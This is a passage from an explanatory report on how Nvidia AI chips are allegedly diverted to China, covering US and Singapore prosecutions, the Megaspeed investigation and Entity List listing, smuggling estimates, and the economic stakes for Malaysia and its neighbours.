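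| Super Micro staff, New York | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a false buyer, at least $510 million of them diverted | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty; three others charged |
| Thai buyers, Georgia | Orders for 1,250 servers, none completed | Thailand | Three people charged |
| EarthMade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | Greg Lui charged |

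Apart from the guilty pleas, these are allegations that prosecutors still have to prove.

The dollar values don't all measure the same thing. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) says the Super Micro defendants are accused of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology, but that figure is the value of what the false buyer bought. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors valued only the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, at $510 million.

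### A buyer inside the United States

Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never took part in a property deal. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), its two owners and their partners used it to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China. Fortune (2025) reports that the group allegedly found customers in China first, then placed orders through Janford and another American company. A man who ran an Alabama electronics company allegedly supplied the chips.

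A sale from one American company to another isn't an export, so BIS doesn't review it. The seller is supposed to check its customer, and could easily question why a property company was buying AI chips. But prosecutors say the Alabama supplier was part of the conspiracy. If they are right, its customer check would not have stopped the sale.

Most of the useful information was in the United States, but different organisations held different parts of it. In one example The Wire China takes from the Hao Global court documents, a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million in January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 H100s and H200s. Hao Global's bank could see the money arrive and leave, but not where the chips would go. Lenovo knew what the chips were, but wouldn't normally see who had funded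 the deposit.

Hao Global received more than $50 million from China in total, and the Florida group allegedly received $3.89 million. Many legitimate American companies receive money from China, so a bank can't treat every transfer as a warning sign. It is much less common for a small company to pass the same sum to a server maker within days, and a bank that reported this pattern would give investigators something to compare with export records.

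The Justice Department did not say what led investigators to Janford. They stopped the last two of Janford's four alleged shipments, after 400 A100s (an older Nvidia chip that also needs a licence) had reached China.

### A user who never takes delivery

In October 2023, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California company, claiming to act for a buyer in Thailand. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that English and two partners intended the servers for China. Of the 750, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China, and English signed a certificate stating that the servers would not go there.

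A genuine Thai buyer didn't need a US licence at the time, so BIS had no application to examine and everything depended on the seller's checks. (Thailand has been on the licensing list only since November 2026.)

Those checks worked in this case. In January 2024, ahead of a compliance review, English asked the seller to copy two partners into the emails. The seller noticed that one partner's company was in China, and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the user in Thailand. English had already paid more than $20 million, but the sale did not go through. Thai authorities were best placed to find out whether the buyer had a data centre, but the two American companies learned enough without them.

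Nvidia told CRN that the case shows "our due diligence process works well" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). The process did work, but it is less reassuring that English allegedly went back to the same seller in April 2024 and tried to order another 500 servers, this time for a second Thai company. That order failed too.

Prosecutors filed charges in March 2026, more than two years after the seller first had doubts. In that time, a buyer can try other sellers who don't know about the earlier refusal. BIS could warn those sellers privately, but a buyer with an innocent explanation would lose business without seeing the accusation.

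### When the seller's own staff help

The Super Micro case is harder for the system because the people accused of helping the false buyer worked for the seller. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, and Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Prosecutors allege they told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers in that company's name. They often went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the buyer, which had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The servers contained H100s, H200s and the newer B200s, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

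As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as though the buyer had enough data-centre space. Prosecutors say there were also thousands of replica servers meant to fool inspectors.

BIS relies on sellers to vet their buyers. In this case, if the charges are true, senior salespeople overruled the staff responsible for vetting. Super Micro says the men deceived the company as well. It is not a defendant, it has cut ties with all three men originally charged, and its independent directors have opened an investigation. But other server makers have the same conflict of interest, since a big order brings in money this quarter and a penalty may come years later, if at all. One remedy would be to require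 sellers to tell BIS whenever a manager lifts a compliance hold on a large shipment of advanced chips.

The country where the buyer claimed to keep the servers had access to a fact that is hard to fake, which is how much electricity the buyer used. In the EarthMade case, one order of 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. If Super Micro's servers cost about the same and held eight chips each:

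$2.5 billion ÷ $281,000 ≈ 8,900 servers

8,900 × 8 chips × 1.25 kilowatts ≈ 89,000 kilowatts, or 89 megawatts

This figure is rough, partly because servers with B200s cost more and use more power. But a customer running close to that many servers would be one of the larger users on the local grid. A lease is easy to forge, whereas the electricity company's records would show whether anyone had switched the servers on. Super Micro and BIS can't demand those records abroad, but the local government probably can.

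The Commerce Department carried out its inspection in December 2025, about seven months after $510 million of servers allegedly went to China over three weeks. Even if the inspectors had identified every replica, they would have been too late to recover those servers.

Sun, the broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

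The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) reports that prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, on 8 December. They accuse Shao, a Chinese citizen, of using several companies as fronts to order servers for customers in China and for Megaspeed, the Singapore company now on the Entity List. One of Shao's companies allegedly develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. American authorities arrested Liaw and Sun in California. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Liaw is awaiting trial while Shao and Chang remain at large. The authorities may never catch Shao and Chang, and the threat of 20 years in prison is a weaker deterrent for people who can stay out of countries that would extradite them.

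### Sending the goods on

Some shipments went to China from American warehouses. In the Operation Gatekeeper case, workers for Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman, allegedly relabeled Nvidia chips with a fake brand, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Hsu's group also falsified its shipping papers, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

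Export checks at the American border should catch this without any foreign government's cooperation, but officers have difficulty choosing which crates to open. They rely heavily on what exporters declare, so they have little reason to look inside a crate of "computer parts" unless they have a tip or have already been watching the exporter. In this operation the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, and detained at least one set of goods before it left the country. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly discussed what story to tell to get those goods released.

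Sending goods through another country first means the American export papers can name a real destination and still hide the final one. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade, used false paperwork and third countries to smuggle servers to China. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, gives the route as Malaysia and Singapore. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months of 2024. Shipping companies usually carry servers rather than buy them, so these payments should have made a careful seller suspicious, but the seller was EarthMade, whose owner is accused of the smuggling.

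Sending the servers on from Malaysia to China required a US re-export licence, but someone could ship them without applying for one. Discovering the diversion then depended on Malaysia. For one order of 27 servers, a person whom prosecutors describe as a co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. But the alleged scheme ran from 2023 to 2024, and Malaysia didn't require a permit to export such chips until July 2025, so the official may have had no obvious Malaysian offence to investigate.

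Some rerouted shipments are discovered at their destination. In late November 2026 the server maker Gigabyte said that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). The first buyer may have sold it in good faith to someone who lied, so to learn who sent it on, investigators would need records from Malaysia or from wherever it went next.

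### The Singapore server case

Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, so its prosecutors built their case on what buyers told suppliers. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that on 1 July 2026 four firms faced charges of false representation. Three belong to the Aperia Group, and the fourth is Luxuriate Your Life.

Three Aperia executives allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. The charges cover November 2023 to February 2025. Li Ming, who controlled Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro that the firm would keep its servers and lease them to other companies.

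Preliminary investigations found that servers went from Singapore to Malaysia. The fraud charges don't cover where the servers went next, so prosecutors don't need to prove that any reached China. This is the main advantage of Singapore's approach, because prosecutors can build a fraud case from emails and order forms that the suppliers already have. An American export case depends on where the goods were going and what the defendant knew about it, and the best evidence may be in China.

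But the case could become awkward if a supplier's own staff knew that a statement was false, as American prosecutors allege Liaw and Chang did in a separate case.

In November, Singapore charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Shi was a director of one company and chief operating officer of another, and that the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Shi faces 41 charges, each punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to S$500,000. The police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the benefits of Aperia's fraud.

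That theory could apply to buyers far down a chain of resellers. If a lie to the manufacturer makes a server the proceeds of a crime, a later buyer can be guilty without having spoken to the manufacturer.

If each of the 917 servers held eight chips, there would be about 7,300 in total, nearly ten times the number of H100s that a Chinese-owned company can now rent at one site before the supplier needs a US licence. The number could be lower, because the police have said only that the servers may contain Nvidia chips.

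The suppliers' customer checks should have caught the alleged lies. Singapore was better placed to catch them, because it could find out whether Aperia had anywhere to run the servers and whether they had left for Malaysia. Accounts differ on what brought the case to light. According to AsiaOne, the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said publicly in March 2025 that an anonymous tip-off had started the investigation and that it hadn't come from another country. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) links the case to an American investigation into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third countries. The minister was in a better position to know what started the case, though publicity about DeepSeek may have prompted the tip.

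Singapore quickly charged three people, in February 2025, but didn't charge the firms until 17 months later. The police have also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Losing the profits may worry traders more than a fine, which they can treat as a cost of doing business.

### How many chips get through

The court cases allow a rough count of the chips involved in known schemes. Three of the American cases involve large completed sales: Gatekeeper ($160 million), Super Micro ($510 million) and EarthMade ($300 million), or $970 million in total. At the price of the EarthMade order, each chip cost about $35,000 with its share of the server:

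$970 million ÷ $35,000 ≈ 28,000 chips

If everything the false buyer bought from Super Micro reached China, the total would be $2.96 billion, or about 85,000 chips. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the Gatekeeper amount includes attempted exports and most of the rest is still an allegation. But it also leaves out any schemes that investigators didn't find.

In 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS had to work largely from press reports and other indirect evidence.

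SemiAnalysis's more recent estimate is in units of power. It says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. The number of chips depends on the model:

1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.25 kilowatts per H100 = 1.2 million H100s

1,500 megawatts × 350 GB300s per megawatt = 525,000 GB300s

The first conversion counts only the power used by the computers, while the second counts the power used by the whole data centre, including cooling, so the two aren't strictly comparable. A GB300 is also much more powerful than an H100, so the smaller number of chips doesn't mean less computing power.

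| Estimate | Period | Chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three American court cases | About 2023 to 2025 | 28,000 to 85,000 | Leaves out undiscovered schemes |
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Relies on indirect evidence |
| SemiAnalysis | Apparently a running total | 525,000 to 1.2 million | Depends on which chips they were |

CNAS's estimate covers a single year, so it is closer to SemiAnalysis's than it seems. At CNAS's median rate, smugglers would have moved 560,000 chips in the four years after the controls began in October 2022, which is close to the lower conversion of SemiAnalysis's figure. But the rate probably wasn't steady, and may have grown as the rules tightened and Chinese developers needed more computing power.

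The court cases account for much less. Investigators may be finding only a small share of smuggled chips, and the outside estimates may also be too high. Press reports can count a chip twice if it changes hands, and black-market sellers have reasons to exaggerate their stock. Public evidence doesn't show which explanation matters more. The Super Micro case makes the high estimates easier to believe. If one buyer could divert $510 million of servers, or some 14,500 chips at the same price, in about three weeks, it wouldn't take many such buyers to reach 140,000 chips in a year.

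Even the highest of these figures, 1.2 million H100s, would be only about 6% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates companies had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia could therefore lose track of that many chips without it being obvious from its sales.

For China the quantities matter much more. In 2024 Nvidia could still sell Chinese companies the H20, a chip it had designed to stay just under the American limits, and SemiAnalysis put those sales at about a million. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, compared with 15,832 for the H100:

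1,000,000 × 2,370 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 150,000 H100s

If the 140,000 smuggled chips were mostly H100s or similar, they added almost as much computing power, measured by TPP, as all the H20s China bought legally. TPP understates the usefulness of the H20, which has fast memory and runs trained models well, but the smuggled chips would still have been especially valuable for training.

Legal sales could now take some of the smugglers' business. BIS has been willing to consider licences for H200s since January 2026, and a Chinese developer that can buy them legally with a warranty has less reason to pay a smuggler. The B200 is too powerful to qualify for the easier policy, so smugglers will probably concentrate on chips like it for as long as Chinese developers can't buy them legally or make anything as good at home.

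## Investigating diversion across borders

Suppose a smuggler buys servers from an American company through a Singapore office and sends them through Malaysia to China. The evidence is then spread across four countries, and police can force people to hand over records only in their own country. The smuggler's actions also may not be a crime everywhere they happened.

### Finding a local offence

Countries rarely make it a crime to break another country's export law, so local prosecutors need an offence under their own law. Usually the offence is making a false statement or not having a required local permit.

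| Country | Possible offence | What prosecutors have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Exporting or re-exporting chips without a licence | Where the chips were going or who was getting them, and that the defendant knew this was illegal |
| Singapore | Fraud by false representation | That the buyer lied to the supplier to get the servers |
| Malaysia | Exporting US AI chips without a permit, since July 2025 | That the chips left Malaysia |
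| Malaysia | Giving Customs false information | That the declaration was false |

The last offence comes from Malaysia's Customs Act 1967, which the trade ministry (MITI) cited in a statement reported in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026). It could help with older cases, because a trader who shipped H100s out of Malaysia in 2024 didn't need the new permit but may still have lied about what was in the boxes.

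Prosecutors can also charge people with handling the proceeds of a local crime, as Singapore did with the buyer of 917 servers. But a local charge covers only part of what the United States objects to. In a fraud case, the supplier has normally received the full price, so the defence can argue that nobody lost money because of the lie.

### Asking another government for evidence

Police officers can ask their counterparts abroad directly for help. This is quick and works well for tips, but the foreign officers can share only what they already have or what people give them voluntarily. A court may refuse to accept this information as evidence.

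The formal method is *mutual legal assistance*, in which one government uses its legal powers to collect evidence for another. If prosecutors in Singapore want an American server maker's emails with a buyer, it typically works like this:

1. The prosecutors write a request that describes the suspected crime, the emails they want and why the emails matter.
2. Singapore's Attorney-General's Chambers sends the request to the US Justice Department.
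3. American officials check that the request meets their legal requirements and, if necessary, ask a court to order the company to produce the emails.
4. They send the emails to Singapore, often on condition that prosecutors use them only in that case.

This can take months or years, while a crate of servers can cross a border in a day.

Many countries also require *dual criminality*, at least before they search premises or force a company to hand over records. This means the conduct must be a crime in both countries, though not necessarily under the same name. An American request that described only an unlicensed re-export might fail in Singapore, while one that described a false end-user certificate as fraud would have a better chance. Extradition usually has a similar requirement. Governments can also refuse or delay help that would harm their own investigations.

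A BIS end-use check avoids most of this because it is an administrative visit and not a search, but the officers can't seize anything.

### Penalties without a trial

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act against a foreign company without foreign evidence, a witness or an extradition, mainly by putting the company on the Entity List. BIS explained in an earlier listing that a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides on additions. Commerce chairs the committee, which can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

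The committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. This is a lower standard than in a criminal trial, where the jury must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant committed the crime. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) act without first warning the company or consulting the public, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

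Liang (2026) reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that BIS treats dealings "of any nature" with a listed company as a red flag. Banks and suppliers may therefore drop the company even where they don't need a licence. BIS also threatened foreign companies involved in evasion with temporary export prohibitions in its November remote-access rule.

This is a sensible tool when waiting for a conviction would let thousands more chips be diverted. But a company can lose much of its business over evidence it hasn't seen and no court has tested. Other companies can also suffer before the government has decided anything. YTL Power, whose data-centre business had Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary as a tenant, lost an eighth of its market value in the week the Megaspeed story became major news. A Malaysian investment banker told Teoh that "no lender will touch you" once the United States opens an investigation.

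### What Megaspeed may have done

Megaspeed began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company, and since November 2023 its owner has been another Singapore company, Swiftdata. Liang cites a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. At $35,000 per chip, the approximate price in the EarthMade smuggling case:

$4.6 billion ÷ $35,000 ≈ 131,000 chips

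The American government has been investigating both whether Megaspeed smuggled chips into China and who really owns the company, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The answers matter because similar-looking facts can have very different legal results:

| What may have happened | Did it break US export law? |
|---|---|
| The chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies rented them | Probably not, before November 2026 |
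| Someone sent the chips on to China without a licence | Yes |
| Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, and sellers shipped chips to it without a licence | Yes, even if the chips never left Malaysia |

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law.

### Two investigations of one company

The American investigation began in 2024, when Commerce Department officials looking for diverted chips noticed suspicious activity, according to a joint statement of 16 November by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Singapore's police and customs officers opened their own investigation in February 2025 into whether several companies that had bought servers, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations.

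Singapore learned that the Americans were interested in Megaspeed only on 24 June 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The two governments had been investigating the same company for more than four months without Singapore knowing about the American investigation. American officials could have asked whether the investigations overlapped after Singapore's home affairs minister spoke publicly about server fraud in March, though they may have had good reasons for secrecy at first.

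In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The records could help show what Megaspeed had bought, but not where the chips were by then. BIS officers went to check in person on 24 June, together with Singaporean law enforcement, and interviewed Alice Huang, the chief executive. Singapore's police also interviewed Huang that day for their own case. They took the chief executive's passport because Huang wasn't based in Singapore and might not have returned for more questioning.

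Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The American departments gave no reason for the decision and didn't say whether it came before or after the visit. Nvidia had at least learned from the request for records that investigators were looking at Megaspeed.

A seller can make such a decision in an afternoon, but it doesn't legally bind resellers that have Nvidia servers in stock. An Entity List entry would have bound them, but BIS didn't make one for another 17 months. Investigators had interviewed the chief executive by the end of June, so the delay is poorly explained by their occasional practice of holding off on a public penalty to avoid alerting a suspect.

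After the visit, the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation. According to *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), the New York Times and Bloomberg reported that the Commerce investigation had stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025. The two departments said they were correcting inaccurate reports, and presented the Justice Department's role as the next step after the visit. But they didn't mention the lawyer's contact and gave no dates after June 2025, so their account doesn't show whether the investigation slowed down.

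### Singapore's requests for help

The servers that Singapore was investigating had gone through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared. Police couldn't determine this from Singapore paperwork alone, so they sought records from the United States and from the countries where the servers had gone.

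Singapore's investigators particularly wanted information from Super Micro, the American server maker, which the ministry says gave "limited cooperation". On 7 July 2025, police and prosecutors met American authorities and asked for help. From September, they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. On 12 November 2026, 16 months after the first meeting, the ministry announced that Singapore had still received little information or assistance about Super Micro.

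Cases built on fraud against suppliers have a serious weakness. The supplier's files should show what the buyer promised and whether the supplier's staff believed it, but a foreign supplier can decline to hand them over. Singapore then needs another government to compel the supplier to do so.

American officials have not publicly explained the delay. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the State Department had nothing to add when asked for a response, and the FBI didn't reply. The Justice Department pointed to its March 2026 announcement of criminal charges against Super Micro's co-founder and two others, and declined to comment further.

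One possible reason, which that answer hints at, is that American prosecutors were building their own case about Super Micro's sales, and sharing evidence could have exposed witnesses or warned suspects. American law also keeps grand jury evidence secret, with limited exceptions. The ministry hasn't said whether Singapore made a formal request for mutual legal assistance. If Singapore relied on meetings and police contacts instead, the Justice Department may have had no request it could take to court.

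In February 2026, Singapore's police decided that they had too little evidence to show Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but concluded that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down Huang's role at Megaspeed. They issued a stern warning, returned the passport on 26 February and barred Huang from re-entering Singapore. Huang left the same day and is now in China, according to a Bloomberg report cited by ChinaTechNews.com.

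American prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges the following month. In December they also alleged that Shuwei Shao, another defendant, had ordered servers for Megaspeed. Some of the prosecutors' evidence might have helped the police in Singapore, but there is no public record of when the Americans obtained it. Neither government mentions an American request to arrest or extradite Huang, so it would be unfair to accuse Singapore of ignoring one when it released him.

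Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began. When asked on 24 November whether the United States had helped enough, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told reporters that "not all" of the information Singapore had requested was forthcoming. The two governments are still trying to establish who used Megaspeed's chips and to verify the purchase documents. They are also working out how the United States can enforce its own controls.

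### Who asked Malaysia?

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 13 November that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request about the case, and that there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia. MITI said the same day that it had not cleared anyone. Its officials had visited data centres where Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix was a tenant, but only as part of regular monitoring.

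A day or so later, the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, gave a rather different impression. Malaysian police had been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers were using the country as a transit point for advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026). The minister said the United States had raised its complaint through MITI, so police reported their findings to MITI, which was responsible for passing them on to the Americans. He didn't say whether police had found any evidence of smuggling.

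The two accounts can both be true, because a complaint to a trade ministry isn't a formal request for evidence, and the police investigation seems to have been about Malaysia's role in general rather than Megaspeed in particular. The distinction mattered because only days earlier, the trade minister had given the lack of a formal foreign request as one reason for not investigating Speedmatrix.

Singapore's account is harder to reconcile. Its home affairs ministry says it sought information from "other destination jurisdictions", and Malaysia is the only destination it names for the servers. Perhaps Singapore's police asked their Malaysian counterparts informally, or the request went to officials who didn't tell the prime minister. If Singapore never asked, its investigators lacked records from the only country they knew the servers had gone to.

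Malaysia could probably contribute a lot, because its investigation involves the central bank and the tax authority as well as police and Customs, so officials could compare payments with shipments. But the police have to send their findings to MITI, which then sends them to Washington, and no public statement shows that Washington has passed them on to Singapore.

### What the listing establishes

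On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The others include Swiftdata; subsidiaries in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand; and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba-owned company in Singapore that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix.

BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. As Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, BIS did not find that any diversion had occurred or identify any chips that had reached the wrong user. The filing also describes the companies as "acting contrary to" American interests, but BIS can list a company based on a significant risk, without finding misconduct.

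No American criminal charges against Megaspeed are publicly known. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will use all legal means to protect its rights.

The listing came late, and it changed less for advanced chips than it might have because Megaspeed had already needed a licence for them since 19 November, when the requirement for companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand took effect. BIS had been considering applications under that requirement case by case, but now presumes it will refuse Megaspeed's. The listing also covers everything else subject to US export law, including less advanced parts that Megaspeed might need for repairs.

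A listing would have mattered much more in June 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay, saying that other departments wanted the listing but "Commerce had the pen". President Trump defended the Commerce Secretary, saying he was being careful not to upset China. If that was the reason, the delay was due to foreign policy, and better evidence from Singapore wouldn't have ended it.

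Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the rule could stop Megaspeed from buying chips, because BIS had left out a footnote it often uses to extend a listing to foreign-made products. BIS disagrees, and seems to be right about advanced chips, because another rule already puts them under US law wherever they are made. The omission could matter more for other foreign-made equipment.

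The list also appears to contain a small error. BIS put PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but MITI says it isn't a Malaysian company and has no data-centre business there. Tan reports that it is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Exporters can still find the company by name, but BIS and MITI could probably have resolved the discrepancy with a quick exchange before publication.

New subsidiaries are a bigger problem. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that would automatically extend listings to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, but it has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027. Until then, BIS has to find any new Megaspeed subsidiary and list it by name.

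The most useful missing evidence is a count of the chips. Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory and check its compliance with export law. If investigators could compare that inventory with Nvidia's sales records and Malaysian import records, and inspect a sample, they would know how many of the roughly 131,000 chips were still in place. If all of them were, large-scale smuggling would be unlikely, but the count wouldn't show who owns Megaspeed or who had been renting the chips.

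## Why some governments adopt controls late or not at all

Malaysia began requiring a permit to send American AI chips abroad in July 2025, almost three years after the first US controls, and it still doesn't make data centres name their customers. Singapore prosecutes people who lie to chip suppliers but won't enforce American export law. Both governments say they don't want smugglers using their countries, but they have a lot of investment to lose, important business with both the United States and China, and limited information and legal powers. American policy has also changed so often that waiting can seem sensible.

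### The investment at stake

Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Star's *Malaysia records RM350.4bil approved investments in 9M26, up 20.7%* (2026) gives the total for all industries, so the share is:

123.5 ÷ 350.4 ≈ 35.2%

Data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion to Malaysia since 2021, according to AsiaOne. Its article *Data centre boom powers Malaysia's Q3 GDP to 5.5% expansion, DOSM says* (2026) reports that they also lifted construction, digital services and electronics manufacturing in the third quarter of 2026, when the economy grew by 5.5%.

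These figures overstate what Malaysians earn from the industry. Companies haven't yet spent all the approved money, and much of the cost of an AI data centre goes to imported chips. But the government announces investment totals every quarter, so it will care if a third of the total is at risk.

The part that depends on China is smaller. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that Chinese owners or tenants account for more than 45% of data-centre capacity in Malaysia and Thailand. If the same were true of Malaysia's newly approved projects, about 56 billion ringgit would depend on them:

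123.5 billion × 0.45 ≈ 55.6 billion ringgit

That is about 16% of all the investment Malaysia approved in those nine months. The new projects may have a different mix of customers, so this is only a rough guide to what a minister might expect to lose by driving Chinese business away.

### How investors and banks reacted

Shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies linked to the data-centre industry, fell by more than 19% at their lowest points on 17 November, the day after BIS announced its November rule, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). These were not closing prices, so they are better evidence of investors' alarm than of lasting damage.

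Lenders' reaction matters more, because most data centres in South-East Asia depend on bank loans. Banks usually syndicate large loans, meaning they split them among several lenders, and the rule has made some banks reluctant to take part. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) describes the Zankore and PaleBlueDot deals below, and The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) describes the other three.

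| Borrower | Financing | Site and customers | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Partly Malaysian sites, with clients including ByteDance | Syndication delayed |
| Zankore | Up to $3.1 billion | Indonesia | Syndication stalled, no money drawn |
| PaleBlueDot | About $600 million | South Korea, for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu | Lenders asking whether it needs a US licence |
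| Digital Halo | $372 million | Malaysia, serving Alibaba | At least one bank declined |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Thailand, expected to serve Tencent | A private credit fund stepped back |

Together these deals are worth about $11 billion. Nvidia is one of the companies developing Zankore, but the lenders still want to know whether the chips can legally go to Indonesia. The remote-access rule also applies to data centres in South Korea, which isn't one of the five listed countries.

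*US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citi and JPMorgan added terms to the Bridge loan about US chip exports. Other lenders may refuse to release money for chips until the borrower has a US licence. A borrower that loses its main customer could still owe interest, construction costs and payments for electricity it has reserved.

Lending hasn't collapsed. Data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion between January and 2 December, up 45% from 2025. But the rule was in force for only the last two weeks of that period, so the total mostly reflects lenders' views before it took effect. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that Malaysia's industry already faced questions about financing and returns, so the rule may not be the only reason for lenders' caution.

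A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen". The manager said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, expecting Chinese demand to follow. Some of the lost capacity may therefore have been speculative and would have failed anyway.

The November reaction is a warning to host governments about the cost of strict rules, but it also weakens the case for lax ones. Malaysia has no customer-disclosure law, but that didn't protect its data centres once lenders started worrying about American law. Lenders now want to know who will use the chips, so operators may have to collect much of the information a disclosure law would require. Such a law would therefore cost the industry less today than a year ago.

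### Missing information and legal powers

A government that wants to control computing power first has to know who is using it. Garcia Herrero found no public data on how much of the region's capacity serves Chinese companies. An estimate based on known owners and tenants puts the share at 32% across Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia combined. Counting every unknown tenant as Chinese raises it to 63%. A minister could reasonably see 32% as manageable and 63% as a reason to leave the industry alone.

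The lack of data results partly from earlier decisions. Malaysia has no official count of its data centres' customers because it never required operators to report them. Without a count, it is hard to judge what a reporting rule would cost or detect. Thailand's commerce minister responded to the November rule by ordering an assessment of the trade at stake, which makes sense but takes time.

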